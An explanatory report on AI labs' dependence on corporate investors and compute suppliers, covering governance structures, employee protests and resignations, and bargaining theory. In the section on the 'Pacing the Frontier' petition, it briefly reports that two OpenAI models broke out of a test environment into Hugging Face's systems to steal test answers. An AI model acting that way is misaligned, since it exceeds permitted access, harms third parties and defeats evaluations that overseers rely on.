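# Corporate dependence, leadership change and the independence of AI labs

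## How AI labs depend on corporate investors, and what independence means

An AI lab is a company, or a division of one, that develops the most capable AI models. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, which is part of Google's parent company Alphabet, makes Gemini. OpenAI and Anthropic are separate companies, but they rely on a few large technology firms for computing power. Several of those firms, mainly Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have also invested billions of dollars in them. Each is a strategic investor, meaning that it holds a stake in a lab and also sells to it, buys from it or competes with it.

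Some lab employees and outside critics fear that corporate investors can redirect a lab, especially when its leadership changes. Siegler (2026) argues in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* that the technology giants are coming to own the labs, and that they avoid controlling stakes only because control would raise alarms. The stakes are easy to document, but it is much harder to establish whether they change what a lab does.

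### Why labs need other companies' chips and money

A lab needs compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI models, at two stages. Training a model occupies very large numbers of specialised chips for weeks or months before any customer pays. Running the finished model, called inference, uses chips for every question a user asks, so the bill grows with use. According to ArcaMax (2026), demand for Anthropic's models exceeded its supply of chips, which caused outages and led the company to limit customers' usage. In April 2026 Anthropic signed agreements for new capacity with Amazon, Google, the chip designer Broadcom and the rocket company SpaceX.

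Amazon, Google and Microsoft already had data centres on the necessary scale, because they rent computing power to other businesses (cloud computing). A lab can build its own, as Anthropic plans to, but that takes time and a great deal of money up front. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) takes its figure from the filing that Anthropic made in October for its stock-market listing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) uses the same filing to put the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Either figure is at least four times the $141 billion that Anthropic had raised by then. Mowshowitz also notes that $131 billion of that money was still in hand, which suggests that by late 2026 chips constrained Anthropic more than cash did.

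In *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), OpenAI said it needed "compute, distribution, and capital" and announced $110 billion of new investment: $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. The announcement also covered five gigawatts of Nvidia computing capacity, three for inference and two for training. (One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.) Verdict reported that Amazon's investment came with an agreement that OpenAI would use two gigawatts of computing capacity. Some of the money that a strategic investor puts into a lab therefore comes back to the investor as sales.

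Corporate investors can also depend on AI labs. In *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, Bishop (2026) found that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue between July and September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total. Microsoft would lose substantial revenue if it drove OpenAI away as a customer.

### Boards, votes and public benefit corporations

Shareholders own a company but do not run it. They elect a board of directors, which approves the largest decisions and can appoint or dismiss the chief executive. Influence over the chief executive therefore depends on who elects the directors, and the investors who supplied the money do not always have that power.

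An ordinary share carries a claim on the company's profits and a vote, but a company can issue shares that separate the two. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of shares for "primarily strategic business partners" that has the same economic rights as the shares on sale to the public but no vote, except where the law requires one. A single founder share has no economic rights and carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects and can remove a majority of the board, so those directors answer to neither the strategic partners nor whoever holds the founder share.

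Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a type of for-profit company. Delaware law, under which it is incorporated, requires its directors to balance shareholders' returns against the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects and the public purpose in its charter. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* called this legal structure a bigger matter than OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and suggested that it might lead some investors to value the shares lower. The law doesn't specify how much weight each interest should get, so directors have room to decide when to accept lower profits for the sake of the mission.

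None of these arrangements protects a lab that is a division of a larger company. The lab's head is an employee, and the parent company's management can replace them like any other senior manager.

### Who owns and leads the main labs

The table sets out the position of the three labs at the centre of the dispute in late 2026.

| Lab | Owner or largest holders | Main compute suppliers | Leader | Who can dismiss the leader |
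|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft, about 27%; OpenAI Foundation, about 26%; SoftBank, about 13% | Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia | Sam Altman, chief executive (as of April 2026) | The board, which the OpenAI Foundation appoints |
| Anthropic | Amazon, 14.6%; Google, 13.4%; neither has votes | Google, Amazon | Dario Amodei, chief executive | The board, most of whose members the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects |
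| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, which owns it outright | Google | Koray Kavukcuoglu, senior vice president | Alphabet's management; Kavukcuoglu reports to its chief executive, Sundar Pichai |

*Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) takes Anthropic's ownership percentages from the final prospectus of 19 November, so they are firm. Amazon also holds notes, which are loans that can convert into shares. Converting all of them would raise its stake to 23.6%, but a cap on its holding currently prevents that.

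OpenAI's figures are less certain. Pritchard's *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (2026) gives the shares of Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and adds that only the Foundation appoints the board. Sina's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026) takes SoftBank's 13% from SoftBank's November results. In February, OpenAI valued the Foundation's stake at "over $180 billion", a little more than a fifth of the company's $840 billion value including the new investment, so the usual figure of 26% may predate the newest investors. LongPort's *Leaked OpenAI Equity Structure*, which describes an unconfirmed list of shareholders from April, gives 25.8%. The Foundation also holds rights to more shares, worth $26.8 billion at the end of 2025 according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), and different counts may treat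 those rights differently. The exact number matters little, since the Foundation's power comes from appointing directors. The leaked list showed Altman with no shares. If that is correct, his position depends on the board's confidence and whatever support he can rally inside the company.

Like Google DeepMind, two other American labs have corporate parents. Meta owns its own lab, and SpaceX owns xAI. SpaceX is also one of the companies that supply compute to Anthropic, a rival of xAI.

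Several investors back both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic. Amazon is Anthropic's largest outside holder and has promised OpenAI $50 billion. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Nvidia also committed $5 billion and $10 billion, respectively, to Anthropic in late 2025. An investor that backs both labs is partly protected if one loses ground to the other, so it may care less about steering either lab than an investor that backs only one. It may also care more about how the two compete.

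### What independence means

An AI lab's independence is its ability to set and keep its own priorities when an investor, supplier or owner wants something else. Priorities here are what the lab does with its staff, compute and releases, whatever its mission statement says. Independence is hard to observe because it shows only when the two sides disagree. If a lab and its largest investor go years without a disagreement, that could mean the investor never interferes, or that the lab never does anything the investor would mind.

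Independence is also different from good conduct. A fully independent lab can be reckless, and an owner with a reputation to protect can make a lab more careful.

Legal separation does not guarantee independence either. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August 2026 to co-found Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation that aims to automate research. Dean told the New York Times that working outside a public company leaves room for decisions that are not purely in the company's financial interest. But Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Alphabet is a founding investor in the new company and will supply its cloud compute.

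An outside company can influence a lab through three channels: compute, money and the choice of leaders.

Compute gives suppliers influence over labs because chips are scarce and suppliers decide who gets them. Anthropic warns in its prospectus, which Lichtenberg quotes, that cloud providers may put their own needs first, or those of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested". Even if a supplier makes no threats, a lab that fears being served last has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Having several suppliers weakens that reason but doesn't remove it.

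Investors influence AI labs partly through the conditions they attach to their money. OpenAI's funding round eventually reached $122 billion, but The Information stressed that the total consisted of commitments, much of which would arrive later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reported that $35 billion of Amazon's share depends on OpenAI either listing its stock or reaching a technological milestone. Terms like these give a lab's managers a reason to favour decisions that release the money, even if the investor never contacts them.

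AI labs can also depend on their corporate investors for revenue. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, up from 11% in 2023, and the cloud companies keep a fee on those sales. Anthropic describes the three as "investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors" at once, and calls the resulting conflicts hard to foresee or manage. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) contrasts the company's fixed compute bills with customers who can leave at any time. For a lab in that position, every month of holding back a model that customers want is expensive.

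Choosing a lab's leaders is the most direct way for a company to steer it. A company that can appoint a lab's head has little need to give orders afterwards, because it can pick someone who already shares its priorities. Alphabet has this power over Google DeepMind, where Kavukcuoglu took over daily management from Demis Hassabis in August 2026. Amazon and Google hold no votes that would let them do this at Anthropic, and at OpenAI the Foundation, not Microsoft, has the power to appoint directors. Any corporate steering of these two labs should therefore come mostly through compute and money.

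### Signs that a lab's priorities have changed

A mission statement costs nothing to keep, so it says little about priorities. Five other things are at least partly visible from outside:

- The compute and staff that a lab gives to safety research, as a share of the total. The absolute number can rise every year in a fast-growing lab while the share shrinks.
- The place of the safety team in the organisation. A safety lead who reports to the chief executive or the board can object to a launch. One who reports to the head of product has to persuade the very person whose launch is at stake.
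- Release decisions, in particular whether the lab delays or withholds a model after bad test results, and who has the final word.
- Limits on military use: what the lab's rules forbid, and whether those rules survive a large government contract.
- Researchers' freedom to publish, including findings that embarrass the company or help its competitors.

Each of these can change for innocent reasons. A lab may publish less because its results have become dangerous to share, and a safety team may move as part of a company-wide reorganisation. A single change is weak evidence. Several changes in the same direction, soon after a new investment or a new leader, deserve more attention, but they still do not establish the cause.

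### Four possible causes, and a test

When a lab's priorities do change, pressure from an investor or owner is one of four explanations that deserve a hearing.

The lab's leaders may have wanted the change themselves. Founders and chief executives change their minds about risk, and many like growth for its own sake.

Competition between labs can produce the same behaviour without investors, because a lab that believes it will otherwise lose to its rivals will hurry no matter who owns its shares. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as saying that Anthropic will slow its development only if the rest of the industry does too, and that it will lose to its rivals unless its AI systems learn to improve themselves.

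Governments also put pressure on AI labs. In 2026 the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) gave Anthropic an adverse supply-chain designation. On 27 August a federal court in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to the timeline in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). A lab that loosened its military rules after such treatment might be responding to pressure from the government rather than from its shareholders.

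Events tend to fit more than one of these explanations. The reshuffle at Google DeepMind was its owner's decision, but it also formalised Hassabis's move towards long-term strategy and science. It came when Google's next flagship model was months late and senior researchers had left for OpenAI and Anthropic.

To separate an investor's influence from other causes of a lab's decision, we can compare the lab with a hypothetical one that gets the same cash and chips from a source with no interest in how it behaves, such as a passive pension fund. If that lab would have made the same decision, the investor did not cause it. The comparison keeps the funding the same because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could operate at its present size on its own funds.

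Under this test, an investor can have influence without issuing an instruction. A lab that drops a project because its managers expect a supplier to dislike it has acted differently because of the supplier. But if an investor and the market both push a lab to release early, and the lab would have done so without the investor, the investor counts as having no influence, even though its pressure was real and might be decisive on another occasion.

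Nobody can observe what a lab would have done without a particular investor, so any judgement about that investor's influence has to rest on indirect evidence. A written demand from the investor, followed by a change the lab had previously resisted, would be strong evidence of influence. Similar changes at labs with quite different owners would suggest that competition or government was the cause. The best evidence of independence would be a lab that defied a company it depended on and kept to its decision despite serious consequences for itself.

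## What AI workers have said and done

Employees see launch plans, test results and internal arguments that outsiders do not, so they may notice a change in a lab's priorities before anyone else. Since 2024, AI workers have resigned publicly, signed petitions, gone to court and, at Google DeepMind, begun to form a union, though few of them name an investor as the problem.

### Resignations at Anthropic and OpenAI

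Jacob Coxon spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. As Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026), Coxon wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly". He thought that OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful.

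Three colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning systems far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Joe Benton, a safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

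This support is stronger evidence than a departing employee's word alone, because all three still had jobs to lose and could compare the account with what they saw at work. But they mostly confirmed how dangerous they think the technology is and how hard the labs are racing. None of the remarks that Nolan and Lichtenberg quote mentions Amazon, Google or any other investor.

Coxon's own evidence about Anthropic is also weaker than his language suggests. He had been there for four months, and in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. His worry was a prediction, perhaps a good one, that a company under pressure to race will eventually "have to cut corners".

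David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that accompany OpenAI's major launches, and left in October 2026 after three and a half years at the company. In an essay for The Atlantic, which Constantin (2026) quotes in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, he wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking enough care. He objected to OpenAI's practice of releasing products and fixing problems as they appear, arguing that it guarantees periodic failures, which grow as the systems become more capable. He also wrote that he never met a colleague there with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

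OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. That week it had shelved the launch of a model that failed its safety tests. But Robinson's complaint went beyond any one launch. He said that he and his colleagues were too busy to consider large changes, and that much of the solution had to be stronger incentives from outside the company.

His account is good evidence that OpenAI's safety staff worked in a hurry, but much weaker evidence about why. A deadline would feel the same to the person writing the safety report whether an investor wanted it or OpenAI's executives chose it to beat Google.

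### The petition to "pace the frontier"

"Pacing the Frontier", the largest joint statement by lab employees, was published on 28 July 2026. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could slow AI development if necessary. It said that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". It did not ask any company to slow down at the time.

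The petition followed OpenAI's disclosure that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), experts explain that the signatories turned to government because a lab that slows down alone may lose ground to a less cautious one. Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324 signatures.

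The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the text. Signing therefore carried little risk for most employees, and the petition isn't evidence of a revolt against management. But it shows that people at very different levels, in labs with different investors and owners, give the same reason for not slowing down. That points towards competition as a cause, because a lab with neutral funding, such as money from a pension fund, would still have rivals.

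*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi), reproduced an early count by Andrew Trask, who divided each company's signatures by its number of employees on LinkedIn. By that count, 546 of 5,567 employees had signed at Anthropic (9.8%), 350 of 10,473 at OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 of 10,219 at Google and Google DeepMind (1.9%). These totals include staff far from research, so the share among researchers was probably higher. The gap between companies is hard to interpret, because Anthropic's employees may worry more or may have found it easier to sign something their chief executive had signed.

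### Google DeepMind's contracts and union ballot

Employees of Google DeepMind have complained about their owner more directly. In one dispute, researchers petitioned their managers to remove a contract clause that forbids them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Unlike an ordinary confidentiality clause, which covers secret information, this non-disparagement clause covers opinions. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reports their fear that the clause could suppress warnings about AI risks.

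Google said that it had always encouraged open discussion of safety and did not plan to enforce the clause against people who had left. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* reported in November 2026 that the company had begun removing the clause from new contracts but had not changed the old ones. One employee said that if the clause was unenforceable, its purpose must be "to basically intimidate people". By 1 December the company was considering amending existing contracts too, according to Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026).

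The clause became public through Sofia Liguori, a physicist who resigned from Google DeepMind over its military contracts. She feared that the contracts did not require enough human oversight of automated systems that can select and kill people within seconds. Similar concerns drive the London union campaign, which began largely in response to the Israeli military's use of the lab's technology in Gaza. The organisers want the right to refuse work on ethical grounds, such as work on tools for indiscriminate killing or surveillance.

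Google DeepMind's British staff voted to unionise in May 2026, the journalist Garrison Lovely reported, but the vote did not oblige Google to negotiate. Talks about voluntary recognition then failed. On 12 November two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite, applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that handles such disputes in Britain. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026) says the unions asked the committee to confirm that they had enough support for a formal ballot, whose result would bind the company. A union official accused management of treating the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind said it had acted in good faith from the outset and had listened to employees on both sides.

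The vote had not yet taken place on 1 December. The union would represent 1,200 employees according to Steinhorn, or roughly 1,000 according to Bot Mutiny. Even a clear victory might not deliver what the organisers want most. Google argues that staff may bargain only over matters such as pay, hours and holidays, and not over its choice of contracts and technologies. If that argument holds, employees will still need the company's agreement to refuse military work.

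### Earlier protests

In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published what became known as the "right to warn" letter. They asked for protection from retaliation for raising concerns and said that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. They also argued that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and that special governance structures would not overcome them.

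Former OpenAI employees came closer to blaming investors in 2025. OpenAI planned a restructuring that would end its nonprofit parent's control of the business, and had said that investors providing money on this scale wanted ordinary shares. In April, twelve former employees sought to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, arguing that the nonprofit's control was essential to the mission. Later that month, other former employees joined academics and campaigners in an open letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. In May, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. The attorneys general had been negotiating with the company, so the decision was not due to the former employees alone.

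Other protests concerned competition, revenue or government. When the safety researcher Steven Adler left OpenAI, Fortune (2025) reported his warning that the labs were taking a risky gamble with humanity. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four prominent departures from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in one week of February 2026. An OpenAI researcher who left that month had "deep reservations" about the company's advertising strategy, according to CNN (2026). Also in February, more than 200 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic's refusal to let its technology be used for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous warfare. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was negotiating with their employers at the time.

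### What the complaints blame

The table sorts the main statements by their principal target. Some placements are debatable, because a worker who objects to a rushed launch may be blaming the executives who ordered it, the rivals they feared, or both.

| Statement | Main target | Also blamed |
|---|---|---|
| "Right to warn" letter, June 2024 | Lab executives | Weak government oversight |
| Steven Adler's resignation from OpenAI, January 2025 | Race between labs | |
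| Former OpenAI staff's court brief and letter, April 2025 | Lab executives | Investors who wanted ordinary shares |
| OpenAI researcher's resignation over advertising, February 2026 | Lab executives | |
| Google and OpenAI staff's letter on military use, February 2026 | Government | |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Race between labs | |
| Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, September 2026 | Race between labs | Lab executives |
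| David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI, October 2026 | Lab executives | |
| Google DeepMind staff's petition on criticism, November 2026 | Lab executives | Owner |
| Google DeepMind union campaign and Sofia Liguori's resignation, 2026 | Owner | Governments that use the technology |

Five of the ten entries are aimed mainly at executives and three at the race between labs. If we counted people instead of entries, the race would come first, because "Pacing the Frontier" alone has more signatures than all the others combined. Huo (2026), in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*, found that the race was also a theme among researchers who spoke to the American broadcaster NPR. The proportions are rough because the entries are well-known protests, not a complete record.

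Google DeepMind, which Google owns, is the only lab where corporate dependence is the main complaint. No entry records a worker accusing Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia or SoftBank of telling a lab what to do. The nearest case is the 2025 campaign at OpenAI, but it opposed a plan that OpenAI's own executives proposed.

This weakens the claim that strategic investors routinely give labs orders. If they did, at least one of the many people who have left angrily would probably have said so. It is much weaker evidence against quieter influence. An investor's wish for faster growth could reach a researcher as a revenue target or a launch date, without any mention of the investor, and the "commercial pressure" that Marks described could easily include this kind of influence.

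### How much weight testimony can carry

Workers' statements are strong evidence of what they believe, especially when speaking costs them money. Coxon told Axios that he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, gave up shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth to avoid signing a non-disparagement agreement. Few people would give up that much for publicity. Robinson hired a public relations firm, which might raise suspicions, but he disclosed this and said that the decision to speak was his alone.

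Sincere workers can still be wrong about why their employers made a decision. A researcher may know that managers cut a safety test from three weeks to one, but not what the chief executive discussed with a cloud supplier the day before. Most of the workers in the table had no reason to attend their employers' negotiations for money or compute. Contracts and board minutes can contain information about investors that a safety researcher doesn't have.

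Workers who speak publicly are also not a reliable sample of those who don't. The signatories in Trask's count made up about 4% of the three companies' employees. The rest include people who disagreed, people who were afraid to sign, and presumably many who never saw the petition. Support on social media is no better as a sample. Lichtenberg points out that Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views, while earlier posts with much the same warning drew a small fraction of that.

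To measure how common a complaint is, researchers would need to survey a random sample of lab employees and promise them anonymity. The survey figures Nolan cites come from a 2022 poll of machine learning researchers in general, in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly severe. They do not measure what lab staff think about investors. Steinhorn interviewed only two current Google DeepMind employees, and both supported the union.

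Shares and contract terms also affect who speaks and what they say. Employees whose wealth depends on their lab's valuation have a reason to keep criticism private, and that reason grows stronger as a stock-market listing approaches. Huamani (2026) noted in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to list when Coxon resigned. Shares in a former employer can instead give someone a reason to criticize its rivals. Coxon still held shares in OpenAI, which might gain from damage to Anthropic, although he attacked both companies.

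Non-disparagement clauses bias the record more predictably, because they suppress complaints about the company that wrote them. Liguori checked other leading labs' terms and found none as restrictive as Google DeepMind's. Google DeepMind's workers, the only ones in the table who mainly blame an owner, therefore also face the greatest contractual risk if they criticise the company, so public statements may understate how many of them object.

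### Why researchers have leverage

Staff can also resist pressure on a lab, whoever it comes from. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, explains that the best AI researchers are extremely scarce and that competition for them pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. A lab can't quickly replace such people, and its rivals would be glad to hire them. Steinhorn says the fear of losing staff has kept Google DeepMind from laying anyone off in years.

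In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a political group that supports the AI industry. Some of OpenAI's researchers had openly criticised the group. In *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, Lovely (2026) draws on internal messages and credits the employees with the reversal.

Employees told Curi that they had also moved OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company went on to back a transparency bill in Illinois and, very late, a bill on independent audits in California. An OpenAI spokesperson instead said that the company's policy positions follow from how quickly its technology is advancing. People close to the labs added that executives were adapting to a political backlash against AI. The employees' part in this wider policy change is harder to separate from that year's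 other events than their part in the Brockman decision, which looks fairly well established.

None of this involved defying an investor. One OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives must put safety first and accept regulation if they want to keep their best researchers. An investor who pushed a lab too hard could drive away the people who make the stake valuable, so even a purely financial investor has some reason for restraint.

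The protection is limited mainly to a small group of elite researchers, and a researcher who leaves OpenAI for Anthropic will still rely on chips and money from some of the same companies. Employees may also want what investors want, as in November 2023, when both groups pressed OpenAI to bring back Sam Altman after its board had removed him.

### The October 2026 dismissals

On 1 October 2026, the week Brockman's retreat became public, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, an independent research organisation that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

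OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken the trust its work requires. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company later told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct. OpenAI did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face investigation and did not publish the specific violations.

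The three former employees responded in a joint letter on 8 October, denying that they had leaked concerns about whether OpenAI could still monitor its latest model or done anything wrong in their dealings with METR. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, in person but never in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with the auditors. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company had accused her of opening an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access to it for recruiting, and its IT staff had not removed that access when she asked.

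Outsiders cannot settle this without the records. A company that holds dangerous technology has good reason to enforce its information rules, and Wang's account suggests that at least one case was about something other than METR. But OpenAI dismissed people who were helping an outside auditor examine its own failure, and gave the public little information to check its reasons.

OpenAI had faced similar disputes before. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* describes one from 2024. In February 2026, CNN relayed a report that OpenAI had fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague and that her dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Beiermeister called the accusation "absolutely false".

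Neither side's account of the October dismissals suggests that an investor was involved. The dismissals still affect what outsiders can learn about investors, because much of that knowledge depends on employees who are willing to talk. Wang warned remaining OpenAI employees that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next". If her former colleagues believe her, they will say less in public, even if OpenAI had sound reasons for all three decisions.

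## How an investor without votes could steer a lab, in theory

Workers' testimony doesn't settle whether investors quietly influence labs. Economists and sociologists have described several ways one company can shape another's decisions without holding any votes. Most of this research is decades older than the AI labs. It suggests when an investor is likely to steer a lab and what evidence that would leave, but it can't show that anyone has done so.

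### Dependence as a source of power

In 1962 the sociologist Richard Emerson argued that power is a property of relationships rather than of people. As Davis and Cobb (2009) summarise the idea in *Resource Dependence Theory*, A has power over B to the extent that A controls something B values and cannot get elsewhere. Two parties can also have power over each other at the same time. For example, General Motors needed car bodies from Fisher Body, and Fisher needed General Motors as its main customer.

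Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik applied this to organisations in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), the founding text of resource dependence theory. They wrote, as quoted by Stanford Graduate School of Business, that dependence makes outside control "both possible and almost inevitable". According to Jaquette's lecture notes, *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson’s Theory of Power*, three things determine how dependent an organisation is: how badly it needs the resource, how freely the supplier can decide who gets it, and how few alternatives exist. A cloud company can choose which lab gets its scarce chips, whereas a power company can't simply refuse to sell electricity, which every organisation needs. If the law obliged cloud companies to serve all labs on equal terms, the labs would need compute just as much, but each supplier would have less power over them.

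*More than a Metaphor* (Wry, Cobb and Aldrich, 2013) describes Pfeffer and Salancik's view that power inside an organisation goes to the people best equipped to deal with outside demands. In a lab that is short of chips, those people are the executives who negotiate for chips. They may start to win arguments with the safety team even if no supplier has an opinion about safety.

Wry and colleagues also stress that a company usually depends on several organisations that want different things and cannot obey them all, a part of the theory that later researchers neglected. This gives its managers some freedom, because they can cite one provider's demands as a reason to refuse another's, a tactic that appears in *Resource Dependence Theory Part II*.

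The evidence for the theory is uneven. Davis and Cobb note that the early tests compared whole industries, and a pattern across industries may not hold for individual companies. They add that one tactic the theory describes, giving board seats to major suppliers, was rare by the 1990s. The theory is probably a better guide to where pressure could arise than to how strong it will be.

### What contracts leave open

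A lab can't protect itself by writing every eventuality into its contracts, because some can't be foreseen. *Financial Contracting* (Hart, 2001) gives the example of IBM and Microsoft, whose contract in 1980 could not have provided for the rise of the internet. Economists call such a contract incomplete, and what matters is who decides in the situations it doesn't cover. In the theory that Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed, the owner of the asset decides how it is used. So if a lab's contract doesn't cover some new use of a data centre, the company that owns the data centre decides whether to allow it.

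The economist Oliver Williamson pointed out that a buyer who can choose among many suppliers before signing a contract may be tied to one of them afterwards. A lab adapts its software to one company's chips and plans its training runs around that company's data centres, so leaving becomes expensive. The supplier can then use that expense to win concessions that the contract never granted, which is known as hold-up. A supplier that has built a data centre for one lab faces the same risk from that lab.

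Yerramilli (2011) models a financier who threatens to liquidate a healthy company to get a larger share of its value. The possibility of such a threat may do harm even if nobody makes one. Hart explains that people have less reason to develop an idea if they need someone else's permission to use it and may have to share the proceeds.

### A worked example

Suppose that a lab depends on one supplier. A break between them would cost the lab 60 and the supplier 40, in any unit of money. Staying together therefore saves them 100 in total. If they bargain as equals, each should end up 50 better off than after a break. Without any concession the lab would be 60 better off and the supplier 40, so the lab hands over 10. The general rule is that the lab concedes half the difference between the two losses:

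(60 − 40) / 2 = 10

Now suppose the lab signs up a second supplier, which cuts the lab's loss from a break to 10. The sum becomes (10 − 40) / 2 = −15, so the first supplier now concedes 15 to the lab. The lab may still buy most of its chips from the first supplier, but it would lose little by leaving.

The supplier's own stake in the lab matters for the same reason. If the single supplier in the earlier example owns a quarter of the lab's shares, it bears a quarter of the lab's loss of 60. Its total loss rises from 40 to 55, and the lab's concession shrinks from 10 to 2.5. The supplier would also bear a quarter of whatever it took from the lab, which gives it still less reason to push. A large shareholding without votes therefore makes a threat to cut the lab off less credible. Revenue has a similar effect, because the more a supplier earns from a lab, the more it would lose in a break.

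How much the lab concedes depends on the imbalance in dependence, not the total amount. If a break cost the lab 600 and the supplier 580, the lab would still concede only 10, although both would have far more to lose.

The model predicts who will concede, but not what they will concede. A supplier that wants only money will usually accept a higher price, which doesn't change the lab's priorities. The lab's independence is at greater risk when the supplier wants something the lab controls, such as an early release or exclusive rights to a model. The risk is also greater when the lab has no cash and can only offer to change its decisions.

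The model can mislead in three situations. The first is when several suppliers want the same thing. If both suppliers in the example insist on faster releases, the lab cannot escape the demand by switching. Having a second supplier protects the lab only on matters where the two disagree, such as price.

The model assumes that two parties bargain, but a lab's leaders may give way before the supplier asks for anything, and may even give up more than it would have asked for. The concession would not appear in any contract, email or board minutes.

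Finally, the lab's wishes can change. Emerson observed that weaker parties sometimes adjust their values so that meeting a stronger party's demands hurts less, a process that Jaquette compares to appeasement. A lab that has persuaded itself that fast releases are good for safety no longer sees them as a concession to its investor. Outsiders would struggle to distinguish this from an honest change of mind.

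### Authority on paper and in practice

The right to make a decision does not guarantee control over it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. In the paper's model, a superior can overrule a subordinate at any time, but if she lacks the information to understand the options, she accepts the subordinate's proposal because choosing blindly could turn out worse.

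If the superior is informed with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*, the subordinate has real authority in a share (1 − *E*) × *e* of cases. If the superior is informed 20% of the time and the subordinate 90%, that share is 72%, even though the subordinate has no right to decide anything. This share grows when the superior is overloaded, when decisions are urgent or when several superiors must agree before they can intervene.

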